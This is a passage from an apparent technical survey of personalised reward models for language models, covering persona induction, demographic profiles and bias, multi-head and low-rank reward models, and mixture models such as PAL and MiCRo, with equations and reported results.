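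A description can also cover a whole user. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers on behalf of each. The fine-tuned model predicted 52.8% of these choices without a profile and 80.3% with the true profile. When GPT-4 Turbo instead inferred each profile from a sample of the choices, accuracy was 63.7% with two choices, 69.6% with eight and 76.2% with 32. Accuracy rose most for a profile that ran against the model's default preferences, from 31.3% without a profile to 76.4% with one inferred from 32 choices. Real people would probably be harder to describe, because here the same language model made the choices and inferred the profiles.

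### Writing a persona from past choices

Few users will write an accurate profile of themselves, and a single choice rarely shows why they made it. Someone who picks the shorter of two answers may have liked its brevity, its tone or a fact that the other answer lacked. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that proposes reasons for a user's choice and tests them against the user's other choices. The method is designed for users with about 5 to 15 preference pairs and sets some of those pairs aside for testing.

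The method has three steps. First, a language model sees a prompt and two answers, guesses which answer the user chose and explains why. The method discards every explanation that led to a wrong guess. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the user's pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts held-out choices. Second, a language model turns those explanations into a short persona. Third, the method uses the persona to select a few of the user's past choices as examples, again keeping the selection that best predicts held-out choices.

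The persona and the examples then go into the prompt of a language model acting as judge, or into the input of a trained reward model. The judge's weights don't change for a new user, but the method needs some of that user's choices to produce a persona. Ryan and colleagues also used training users to optimise the instructions for writing a persona, and these instructions carried over to other models.

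The persona is plain text, so a user could read and correct it, which is impossible with 40,960 numbers, but it may still be wrong. PRISM participants had stated what they wanted from a chatbot, and the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona strongly matched its owner's statement. For personas written by Llama 3.3 70B, it found a match in 56.1% of cases, compared with 46% to 47% when the statement came from a random other participant. The personas therefore contain some information about their owners, but much of their content would suit almost anyone.

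### Past choices as the input

A developer can also give the model the past choices directly, without summarising them. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) did this in *Group Preference Optimization* with a small separate network. They use "group" for any set of people, including a single person. The language model stays frozen and turns each prompt-answer pair into one vector $z$, the average of the pair's token vectors. The small network receives some of these vectors with the group's scores $s$ for them, and predicts the group's scores for other answers.

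Training imitates the arrival of a new group many times over. At each step, the algorithm picks a training group $g$ with $n$ scored answers and randomly chooses $m$ of them as the known examples $C$. It then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \ln p_\theta\big(s_i^g \mid z_i, C\big)\right], \qquad C = \{(z_1,s_1^g),\dots,(z_m,s_m^g)\}.$$

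The network has no information about the order of the examples, so shuffling them doesn't change its prediction. Because the number of examples, $m$, varies during training, the network learns to work with few examples as well as many. It can adapt to a group it has never seen by few-shot adaptation, in which the developer supplies some of the group's scores and the network makes predictions without further training.

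Zhao and colleagues tested the method on opinion surveys, where a group's score for an answer is the share of its members who chose it. Its predictions matched the real distributions 7.1% better on average than the best alternative for 22 American demographic groups, and 8.4% better for 14 countries. Predicting answers to multiple-choice surveys is simpler than comparing long chatbot answers. When Dong and colleagues applied the method to preference pairs, it adapted well to new simulated users in one dataset but failed to learn the opposed preferences in P-SOUPS.

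Newer methods give a user's past choices to a generative reward model, which writes an evaluation before giving a score. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba developed one such model, P-GenRM. Its input is the current prompt, the candidate answers, a random sample of the user's past choices and any criteria the user has stated. The model first writes a persona suited to the situation, then a list of weighted criteria, and finally a score for each answer. Because it writes a new persona for every prompt, it can represent someone who wants brief answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation.

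Training has three stages. The model first imitates evaluations that another language model wrote and the researchers filtered. It then learns by reinforcement, with the user's stated criteria hidden, so that it has to infer them from past choices. It gets one reward for scoring the chosen answer higher and another from a language-model judge that checks how well the evaluation covers the hidden criteria. In the last stage, the researchers gradually add harder pairs and drop the judge's reward.

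P-GenRM also borrows from similar users, much as a film recommendation service does. It groups users into clusters by their inferred preferences, places each new user in the nearest cluster and finds the $n$ most similar users. It then scores an answer $m$ times from the user's own record and once from the record of each similar user:

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j^{\text{own}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k^{\text{similar}}.$$

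The paper reports an average improvement of 2.31% over earlier methods on personalised reward benchmarks, plus a further 3% from this combined scoring. Combining the two averages reduces the noise from having only a few choices, but they count equally, so other people's preferences make up half of every score. This probably helps users with common tastes, but if a user's nearest neighbours are still quite different, it pulls the score towards preferences that user doesn't share. Combined scoring also requires the model to write $m+n$ evaluations, whereas an ordinary reward model calculates a score without writing any text.

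### When the description is a demographic label

Demographic profiles are the easiest descriptions to obtain, because many platforms already hold them. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested whether giving a language-model judge such a profile brings its ratings closer to those of the group described. The study used 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three rating tasks: the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of work emails. The human data were 43,402 ratings by 971 people on five-point scales.

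For each text, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the five possible ratings with the ratings from each demographic group. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1, and a drop of 0.25 is equivalent to moving all the probability one step further from the group's ratings. They ran each model once without a profile and once with a profile that gave one or two of the rater's attributes (gender, age, race or education).

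Without a profile, the models were closest to White and college-educated raters. Among the 11 base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, adding a profile helped 10. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged. The average effect on the instruction-tuned models was near zero, but profiles brought them closer to White raters and to men, and further from women and from Asian and Black raters. The loss for Black raters averaged 0.033. On offensiveness it was 0.074, which is like moving about 30% of the probability one step in the wrong direction. The largest effect in the study was a loss of 0.087 on offensiveness for the combined profile of a Black woman.

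The average ratings help explain the losses. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each group's offensiveness ratings were from the overall human average and how far the profile moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings.

| Group in the profile | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
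| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women's offensiveness ratings were almost exactly average, but the profile still raised the models' ratings. For Black raters, the profile shifted the models' ratings in the right direction but by about 50% too much. On politeness, Asian raters' ratings were 0.027 below average, but the profile raised the models' ratings by 0.029. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profile leads the models to reproduce a stereotype of the group instead of its actual judgements.

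A closer match to people's ratings can be equally misleading. Without profiles, the models rated politeness at 0.38 on average, compared with 0.58 for people, so almost any upward shift brought them closer to everyone. Larger shifts improved the match, even though only 5 of 11 profiles moved the models in the direction that the group differed from the average.

These judges rated single texts, each with only about six human ratings, and the effects in trained reward models may differ. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about a reward model in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a person as Black or white, or as female or male. They kept the pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, where this detail should not affect the answer according to a language model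 following a policy written with domain experts.

A small chatbot wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, then scored each answer under both versions of the prompt. The researchers counted only answers whose wording did not need to change with the person described, so the scored text was identical under both versions. The table shows how much higher the score was under the white or male prompt.

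| Change in the prompt | Average difference | Comparisons favouring white or male prompt | Answers written for white or male prompt | Answers written for Black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.243 | 69.0% | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Gender | +0.236 | 73.8% | +0.379 | +0.088 |

Most of this difference is a constant of about 0.24 that applies to every answer to a given prompt. The constant does not affect which answer scores higher, because it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. It would matter if a developer compared raw scores between users, for example to check whether the chatbot serves one group worse than another.

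The last two columns show an effect that doesn't cancel. Changing "female" to "male" in the prompt raised the average reward by 0.379 for answers written for the male prompt and by 0.088 for answers written for the female prompt, a difference of 0.291. If the model had rated two such answers equally before the change, it would afterward give the one written for the male prompt a 57% chance of being preferred. The corresponding figure for race is 54%.

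These shifts are small, but reinforcement learning can amplify them. When Demir and colleagues trained a chatbot against this reward model, its answers became more helpful overall but differed more between groups. Their best remedy was to swap words such as "she" and "he", score the answers for both groups under the same prompt, and penalise the remaining difference. This slowed the growth of the bias but did not stop it.

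Neither study trained a model on choices labelled by group. Such training should correct some of these errors, because a model that predicts different choices for women and men will have a higher loss if their choices don't differ. If a group has few pairs, though, the model will still rely mostly on what it already associates with the group's name. A neutral identifier such as "group 7" avoids this problem, but the model then has to learn everything about the group from that group's pairs.

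A developer who uses demographic labels can score the same two answers under each label and check whether the reward gap changes as much as the groups' real choices do. In the running example, the gap should reverse on the disputed pair and stay the same on pairs where A and B agree.

Past choices appear to be better evidence of a user's preferences than demographic labels. In Ryan and colleagues' test on PRISM, with Llama 3.3 70B as judge, accuracy was 57.8% with selected past choices, 53.9% with demographic details and 54.4% with no user information. On offensiveness, the instruction-tuned judges matched Black raters better with no profile. For a new user, who has no past choices, it may therefore be safer to start by assuming a generic user or asking what the person wants than by using a demographic label.

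## How do shared features with separate output heads work?

A multi-head model distinguishes between users only in its last layer. The shared layers turn the prompt and the answer into a list of $d$ features, $e(x,y)$. The head of group or user $u$ is a list of $d$ weights $v_u$, and the reward is the weighted sum of the features:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top v_u.$$

Training on one of group B's pairs changes group B's head and the shared layers, but not group A's head. Interference can therefore arise only in the shared layers. Freezing those layers prevents interference, but each head must then learn its $d$ weights from one group's pairs alone.

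### One head per annotator

The design comes from research on classifying text, where people often disagree about what counts as offensive. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had judged whether the posts were hate speech, with about three judging each post. The paper added a head for each annotator to BERT, a small language model from Google that produces 768 features for a text. A post with three judgements trains those three annotators' heads and the shared layers.

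The table shows F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of hateful posts a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. The separate models or heads predict the majority label by voting.

| Model | F1, each annotator's labels | F1, majority label | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | – | 57.3 | 20.5 |
| Separate model per annotator | 60.9 | 53.5 | 158.4 |
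| Shared layers, one head per annotator | 63.2 | 59.5 | 22.3 |

The multi-head model predicted individual annotators better than separate models and took a seventh of the training time. However, a variant with a single layer producing all 18 outputs scored only 60.7 and 56.9. That variant can represent almost the same functions, so part of the gain probably comes from details of the training.

A head still needs enough examples of its own. On a second dataset, in which 82 annotators labelled emotions in Reddit posts, the multi-head model beat the majority-label model on only two of six emotions. Six annotators had fewer than 100 training examples each, and some heads had no positive example of an emotion. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 examples, the multi-head model did better on four of the six emotions, though the ranges of scores largely overlapped.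 *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) addresses the shortage by modelling clusters of annotators who tend to agree, which predicted labels better than majority voting or modelling each annotator individually.

### From 4,096 weights to eight

A multi-head reward model has the same structure but trains on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Reward models with 8 billion parameters typically produce 4,096 features, so full heads for 1,000 users contain about 4.1 million weights. That many weights are easy to store, but few users will supply enough pairs to estimate the 4,096 weights in their own head.

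A low-rank reward model assumes that people's preferences differ in only a few ways. It has a small number $K$ of shared reward directions, each a list of 4,096 weights, and builds every user's head as a weighted sum of them:

$$v_u = V w_u, \qquad r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V w_u.$$

The matrix $V$ has 4,096 rows and $K$ columns, where $K$ is the rank and each column is a shared direction. The list $w_u$ contains $K$ user weights.

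| Numbers to learn, 1,000 users | Full heads | Rank 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared directions | – | 32,768 |
| User weights | 4,096,000 | 8,000 |
| Total | 4,096,000 | 40,768 |
| For one new user | 4,096 | 8 |

The total falls by a factor of 100, and the number of weights to estimate for a new user falls by a factor of 512. By the earlier approximation of $d/(2N)$, reducing the extra loss from estimating the weights to 0.05 nats takes about 41,000 pairs for a full head and 80 pairs for eight weights. This estimate excludes the extra loss from learning $V$, which all users share, and any error from preferences that don't fit into eight directions.

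Two directions are enough for the running example. Let direction $c$ reward correct answers and direction $s$ reward the style of answer 1. Group A has weights (1, 1) and group B has (1, −1). If the two answers in the disputed pair are equally correct and differ by 2.2 along $s$, their reward gap is +2.2 for A and −2.2 for B. On a pair that differs by 3 along $c$ and not at all along $s$, the gap is +3 for both groups. Someone who cares about correctness but not style belongs to neither group and gets the weights (1, 0).

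*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to collaborative ranking, which recommender systems use to fill in a table of users and products from a few comparisons per user. A table with a column for every possible prompt and answer would be impossibly large, so a low-rank reward model calculates the entries from features instead.

The linear form also helps when a developer uses the finished reward model to train chatbots. Bose and colleagues point to existing methods that train one chatbot for each shared reward and combine them according to any user's weights. With eight shared rewards, a developer would train eight chatbots instead of one for each of 1,000 users.

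### Three ways to learn the shared directions

LoRe was one of three low-rank reward models that separate teams published in March and April 2025. The others were PReF, introduced in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), and the reward-feature model (RFM), introduced in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025). Barreto and colleagues describe all three as the same architecture. The models differ in how they learn the shared directions, which user weights they allow, and how they fit a new user.

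| | LoRe | PReF | RFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the features | Existing reward model, frozen in the tests | Small language model, trained on the choices | Language model, trained on the choices |
| User weights | Non-negative, adding up to 1 | Any sign, with a penalty on size | Any sign |
| Fitting a new user | Same loss as in training, with $V$ frozen | Logistic regression on questions chosen for that user | Logistic regression on about 30 choices |

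LoRe learns $V$ and the user weights together. If $\Delta_i$ is the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one, and user $u$ has $N_u$ pairs, it minimises

$$\sum_u \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i=1}^{N_u} -\ln \sigma\big(\Delta_i^\top V w_u\big).$$

Dividing by $N_u$ gives every user equal influence on the shared directions, however many pairs they supplied, so a group's influence depends on its share of users rather than its share of pairs. The developer chooses the rank by testing values from 2 to 50 on held-out pairs.

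Learning $V$ and $w_u$ together can fail because the loss depends on their product and has many local minima. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore start with a table with a row for each user, a column for each pair of answers, and a 1 or 0 recording each choice. Singular value decomposition, a standard method for approximating a table by a few patterns, gives starting values for $V$ and $w_u$, which ordinary training then refines. Without these starting values, accuracy varied much more between training runs, especially for new users. A similar instability may explain why P-RLHF's version with two shared embeddings did so poorly for the minority.

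The starting table is useful only if several people judge the same pairs. PRISM participants each had their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to add judgements simulated by a language model, giving each prompt the preferences of 50 users.

PReF also chooses which questions to ask a new user. It looks for a pair of answers that differ along the directions where the user's earlier choices leave the weights most uncertain. If $q$ is the difference between the two answers' shared rewards, the uncertainty about the user's reward gap is proportional to

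$$\sqrt{q^\top H^{-1} q},$$

where the matrix $H$ grows with each answered question and records how much the choices have revealed in each direction. On PRISM with simulated judgements, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. With 40 choices per user, using more than six shared rewards brought little further gain.

Shenfeld and colleagues then tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using shared rewards learned from simulated users. After each volunteer had made 15 choices, the volunteers preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Part of this preference could come from a general improvement in the answers rather than from personalisation. Showing people answers fitted to somebody else's weights would separate the two effects.

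Barreto and colleagues tested whether learning the features requires knowing who made each choice. They defined 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs, and simulated raters who liked or disliked each one, which allows 8,192 different raters. RFM was not given these properties and had to learn useful features from the raters' choices. With 32 learned features and ten choices from each new rater, it correctly predicted about 70% of further choices. The researchers also refitted the last layer of a pooled reward model to each new rater, but this did not improve its predictions.

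They conclude that features learned without user information don't capture how people differ. That would be a problem for LoRe, whose features come from a pooled reward model. But the refitted layer probably had far more than 32 weights, and ten choices may have been too few to estimate them. The result therefore doesn't show that the features lacked this information.

Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many features, RFM can turn into a collection of independent reward models, one per rater, and lose the benefit of sharing. All three methods also produce a single estimate of each user's weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises this for ignoring how uncertain the estimate is.

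### Opposite tastes on one shared direction

With only one shared direction $v$, user $u$'s reward is $w_u\, e(x,y)^\top v$. If weights can't be negative, no two users can rank a pair of answers in opposite orders. LoRe also requires each user's weights to sum to 1, so with one direction every user's weight is 1 and LoRe is a pooled reward model. If weights can be negative, the same direction can represent groups with opposite preferences, such as group A with a weight of +1 and group B with a weight of −1.

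Eldagla, Rane and colleagues tested this on simulated users in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (November 2026). A language model wrote 20 answers to each of 60 prompts, one high and one low on each of ten qualities. Sixty simulated users, who each liked some qualities and disliked others, judged answers from this same set. On 37% of the distinct pairs of answers, at least two users made opposite choices.

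The researchers compared LoRe with their own method, which allows weights of either sign, after correcting an error in LoRe's released code that had affected its published accuracies. On prompts that did not appear in training, their method reached an accuracy of 0.890 at rank 1, while LoRe reached 0.509, which is close to chance. At rank 2, LoRe reached 0.888.

LoRe catches up because it can use $v$ and $-v$ as its two directions. A user who likes what $v$ rewards puts more weight on the first, and a user who dislikes it puts more on the second. The same trick works at any rank. Suppose a user's signed weights on $v_1,\dots,v_K$ are $a_1,\dots,a_K$. Add one more direction, $v_0 = -(v_1+\dots+v_K)$, and choose a number $m$ large enough that every $a_k + m$ is non-negative. Then

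$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (a_k+m)\,v_k + m\,v_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k v_k.$$

Making the directions longer also lets the weights add up to 1. Ruling out negative weights therefore requires at most one extra direction, which matters a lot at rank 1 but very little at rank 8. Bose and colleagues never used a rank below 2.

The simulated population was also easy to fit with signed weights. At rank 1, signed weights can produce only two rankings, one the reverse of the other, and those two accounted for 89% of the choices. The 60 users must therefore have differed mostly along a single axis, despite the ten qualities. Modelling real people's preferences may take more directions.

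Signed weights have a more practical advantage when a new user's tastes lie outside the range of the training users' tastes. Under LoRe's rule, a user's reward gap between two answers is a weighted average of the gaps that the shared directions give, so if all eight directions favour answer 1, the model must predict that every user prefers answer 1. Suppose everyone in the training data liked short answers, some more than others. LoRe may then learn only directions that favour brevity, and no choice of weights could represent a newcomer who likes long answers. Signed weights can be negative, so fitting them to the newcomer's choices can reverse the preference.

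Neither version can represent a taste that requires a direction missing from $V$. If no training user cared whether an answer was formal, the shared directions may not measure formality, and a new user's choices can't add it. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) proves a related result that efficient learning requires users' weights to collectively cover every reward direction that can change which answer is best.

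The user weights also stay the same for every prompt. The model can't represent someone who wants brief answers about code but long ones about medicine unless a shared direction already depends on the topic, for example by rewarding brevity only when the prompt is about code.

### Why a single direction has no fixed meaning

A low-rank model looks easy to interpret. If one column of $V$ measured politeness and another measured length, an auditor could read off what each user wants. But when the weights are unconstrained, the choices do not determine the columns. For any invertible $K \times K$ matrix $R$,

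$$(VR)(R^{-1}w_u) = V w_u,$$

so a model with directions $VR$ and weights $R^{-1}w_u$ gives every answer the same reward for every user. No amount of preference data can favour one version over the other.

The running example has two such versions, which make the same predictions for every pair. In the first, the directions are correctness $c$ and style $s$, with weights (1, 1) for group A and (1, −1) for group B. In the second, they are $c+s$ and $c-s$, with weights (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. The first version suggests that the groups agree on correctness and disagree on style, while the second suggests two types of people with nothing in common.

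Claims such as "direction 3 is politeness" are therefore hard to justify. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a suitable $R$ can give a column any degree of similarity to a concept without changing any prediction. Penalising large user weights, as Shenfeld and colleagues do, limits the choice of scale but still allows rotations of the directions, because a rotation doesn't change the length of a user's weight vector.

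LoRe's rule narrows the possible directions and weights but may still allow more than one set. The directions $c+2s$ and $c-2s$ also fit the example, with weights (0.75, 0.25) for A and (0.25, 0.75) for B. In each pair, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, as in the second version above.

It is safer to interpret quantities that are the same in every version, such as a user's complete head, $Vw_u$, or the differences between users' heads. Shenfeld and colleagues interpreted principal components, the directions along which the scores vary most. These don't change when the columns are rotated. They gave GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring answers on each component and asked it to label the component. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely resembled the traits they had given their simulated users.

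The concepts used for comparison can be unstable too. Eldagla and colleagues represented a concept such as fluency as the average difference in features between texts with more and less of it. They had two language models write these texts from identical instructions. Across six concepts, the two models' directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.67, where 1 means identical. For "repetition" the similarity was −0.25, so the two directions were partly opposed. A claim that people reward or penalise repetition could therefore depend on which language model wrote the examples.

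### A population part and a personal deviation

A single list of weights per user mixes what everyone wants with what is particular to that user. Eldagla and colleagues separate the two by writing

$$w_u = \bar w + \delta_u,$$

where $\bar w$ is the same for all users and $\delta_u$ is user $u$'s deviation. The loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss over all pairs, plus two penalties:

$$\lambda_{\text{pop}}\lVert V\bar w\rVert^2 + \lambda_\delta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\lVert V\delta_u\rVert^2,$$

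where $N$ is the number of users. The second penalty keeps a user close to the population unless that user's choices give good reason to depart from it. Both penalties apply to the resulting reward directions rather than to the weights, so they are the same for every equivalent choice of $V$. Unlike in LoRe, users influence the shared directions in proportion to how many pairs they supply.

Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves a pooled model, and the resulting drop in accuracy measures how much the personal parts contributed. Another test of personalisation is to score a user's pairs with another user's head. On one split of the simulated data, accuracy was 0.91 with the user's own head, 0.58 with another user's and 0.52 with one head for everyone. On two datasets of real people's choices between chatbot answers, the personal parts gave no reliable gain.

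For a new user, the deviation starts at zero and grows with the evidence. Suppose the population part gives a reward gap of 0.66 on pairs like the disputed one, and the penalty is half the squared deviation from that gap. If a newcomer from group B chooses answer 2 once, the estimated gap falls to 0.13, which still favours answer 1. A second such choice brings it to −0.23. After ten choices, nine of them for answer 2, it is about −1.0, less than half of group B's true gap of −2.2. The penalty keeps the model from overreacting to one odd choice, but it also makes the model slower to learn that a user differs from the majority.

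Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) applied it to preferences between AI-generated images. A vision-language model labelled 50,000 images for about 512 visual attributes, such as art style, colour palette and mood. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, reduced these attributes to 50 dimensions. A second network learned to score new images on the 50 dimensions, and each user's reward is a weighted sum of these scores. The user's weights are $G + b_u$, where all users share $G$, $b_u$ is the user's deviation from it, and a penalty keeps $b_u$ small.

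The data came from 631 real users of Pick-a-Pic, a website where people generate images and choose between them. The researchers held out 50 pairs per user for testing, which left most users with more than 60 for training. Accuracy was 77.1% with the full method and 69.5% when everyone had the same weights. This 7.6-point gain may not carry over to people who have made only a few choices, because the 631 users were those with the most pairs in the dataset.

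Most of that gain came from giving each user personal weights. When Bai and colleagues fitted each user's weights separately instead of estimating $G$ and the deviations together, accuracy was still 76.7%. Joint estimation helped by 1.1 points for users with 21 to 30 training pairs and 0.7 points for those with 31 to 60. It made no difference for those with 11 to 20, who should benefit most from population data because they have the least of their own. The 21-to-30 group had only 55 users, so its accuracy on a single split has a sampling error of about 0.8 points. The comparison also understates the value of a population component, because the separate fits still pulled each user's weights towards a common set.

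## How do mixture models find groups that nobody has labelled?

To fit a mixture model, developers choose the number of typical preference patterns, $K$, but they don't have to define the groups. Training estimates what each pattern rewards and how much weight it gets.

Two different kinds of model go by this name. In one kind, each user has weights over the patterns, and the weights apply to all of that user's choices. In its simplest version, every person follows a single pattern, and pattern $k$ accounts for a share $\eta_k$ of people. Let $\Delta_{k,i}$ be the reward gap that pattern $k$ gives between the chosen and the rejected answer in pair $i$, and let $D_h$ be the pairs that person $h$ judged. Training maximises

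$$\sum_h \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \prod_{i \in D_h} \sigma(\Delta_{k,i}).$$

In the other kind, a small network called a gate or router calculates the weights from the prompt, so that different criteria can govern different questions. Training then maximises

$$\sum_i \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x_i)\,\sigma(\Delta_{k,i}),$$

where $\pi_k(x_i)$ is the weight of pattern $k$ for prompt $x_i$.

Under the first formula, one pattern has to account for all of a person's choices, so the data must show which choices came from the same person. The second formula treats every pair separately, so it doesn't need that information, but it gives two people who send the same prompt the same weights. On the disputed pair in the running example, a prompt-based gate can at best weight the patterns 70/30 and predict 66% for everyone, as a pooled model does.

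### Placing a user after three choices

Suppose a mixture model has already learned the patterns of groups A and B, and a new user judges three pairs like the disputed one. Before the first choice, the probability that the user belongs to group B is 30%, group B's share of the population. Bayes' rule multiplies each group's share by the probability that a member would make the observed choices, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

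| Answers chosen so far | Probability under A | Probability under B | User belongs to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 79% |
| 2, 2 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 97% |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 79% |

The third choice cancels the second. For the next such pair, the model predicts answer 1 with probability 0.79 × 0.1 + 0.21 × 0.9 = 0.26. The hard clustering in MaxMin-RLHF would put this user wholly in group B and predict 0.1, which is overconfident after three choices that don't all agree.

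Identifying a member of a small group takes more choices. If group B made up only 1% of the population, the probability that a person belongs to it would be 8% after one choice of answer 2, 45% after two and 88% after three.

In practice, the patterns are unknown too. The standard solution is expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first applies Bayes' rule to each person's choices to estimate how likely they are to follow each pattern. The second retrains each pattern on everyone's preference pairs, weighted by those probabilities. The user in the table would have a weight of 0.79 for pattern B and 0.21 for pattern A. Each pattern's share then becomes its average weight across all users. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) use this method in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* to train chatbots directly on preference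 pairs, but the same two steps work for reward models.

The 79% measures uncertainty about which pattern the user follows, and further choices would usually push it towards 0 or 100%. Some people, though, have tastes that lie between two patterns.

### Users as blends of typical users

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, represent each user as a blend of $K$ typical users, which they call prototypes. They build on the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. In that model, each person has an ideal answer in mind and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The first version of their method, PAL-A, uses the reward

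$$r_u(x,y) = -\lVert f(x,y) - f(a_u)\rVert^2, \qquad a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\,p_k.$$

Here $f$ is a learned function that places answers in a space where distance reflects how different they seem to people. The point $a_u$ is user $u$'s ideal, and $p_1,\dots,p_K$ are the prototypes' ideals. As in LoRe, the weights $w_{uk}$ can't be negative and must add up to 1, so $a_u$ is a convex combination of the prototypes.

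Suppose $f$ measures only length, in hundreds of words, and the two prototypes have ideal lengths of 50 and 250 words. A user who weights them equally has an ideal length of 150 words. A 100-word answer gets a reward of −0.25 and a 300-word answer gets −2.25, so the user should choose the shorter one 88% of the time. The user would also prefer the 100-word answer to an empty one. A reward that only rises or only falls with length can't express both preferences, because it always gives its highest score to either the shortest or the longest answer.

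In PAL-A, each user's ideal is fixed. PAL-B makes it depend on the prompt:

$$r_u(x,y) = f(y)^\top \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\,g_k(x).$$

Each $g_k$ maps the prompt to a direction that prototype $k$ prefers. A prototype can therefore favour short answers about code and long ones about medicine, while the user's weights stay the same. PAL-B is close to a low-rank reward model whose shared directions change with the prompt.

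The developer trains the functions and prototypes on everyone's pairs, and each user's weights only on that user's pairs. For a new user, the developer freezes the shared parts and fits $K$ weights. Until the user has made some choices, the average weights of the known users can serve as a default. The 2026 benchmark *Personalized RewardBench* describes the original method as limited to users seen in training, because it stores a separate weight vector for each of them.

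### How well PAL recovers the patterns

Chen, Chen and colleagues tested PAL on TL;DR summaries, using the simulated length preferences from Li and colleagues. The table shows accuracy on pairs outside the training data.

| Method | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Li and colleagues' user embeddings | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL-B, language model frozen | 79.5% | 74.7% |
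| PAL-B, language model also trained | 92.8% | 91.6% |

The best PAL model had about 6.3 billion fewer parameters than the embedding method. It led by 36 points on new users, but the comparison was uneven because PAL received ten choices from each new user and the embedding method received none. The result does show that ten choices are enough to place someone between two sharply opposed prototypes. With 20 choices per new user, PAL was as accurate for new users as for known ones.

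In one test, the researchers added red or blue filters to images from the Pick-a-Pic dataset and simulated two groups, one preferring red and the other blue. In the version with the most filtered pairs, PAL-B reached 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model.

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of *PAL*, also varied the number of prototypes, $K$. They simulated two to six groups of users with different interests, such as art or mathematics, who said whether they agreed with various statements. Accuracy approached 100% as $K$ reached the true number of groups, provided each user supplied enough answers. With more prototypes, the model also needed more answers from each new user. The 2025 paper gives a theoretical reason for this, which is that in a linear version of PAL-A with enough training users, the number of pairs needed from each user grows with $K$ rather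 than with the number of features.

The earlier paper's results on people's actual TL;DR choices were much weaker. Accuracy for known users was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten, so extra prototypes barely helped. Chen and colleagues attribute such results to how the data were collected. A mixture model can't find groups when most of the disagreement has been removed from the data. TL;DR judges followed a strict rubric, and the project kept only those who agreed well enough with the researchers. In Pick-a-Pic, more than one user labelled 12,487 of the training pairs, and different users disagreed on only 701 of those.

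### Letting the prompt choose the criteria

Most public preference data doesn't record who made each choice. Shen and colleagues designed MiCRo for such data, using a gate that depends on the prompt. In the first stage, they freeze a 3-billion-parameter reward model and train $K$ heads on its features, together with a small router that weights the heads. Their loss is the negative of the prompt-based formula above, averaged over pairs, plus a penalty that pushes the router towards equal weights so that no single head gets most of the weight.

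The router can't tell what a particular user wants, so the second stage adds a criterion in words to the prompt, such as a request for technical accuracy. This stage uses 50 labelled pairs per criterion. For each pair, the algorithm updates the weight $\omega_k$ of every head in proportion to how well the head predicted the choice:

$$\omega_k' = \frac{\omega_k\,\sigma(\Delta_k)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j \omega_j\,\sigma(\Delta_j)^{1/\tau}}.$$

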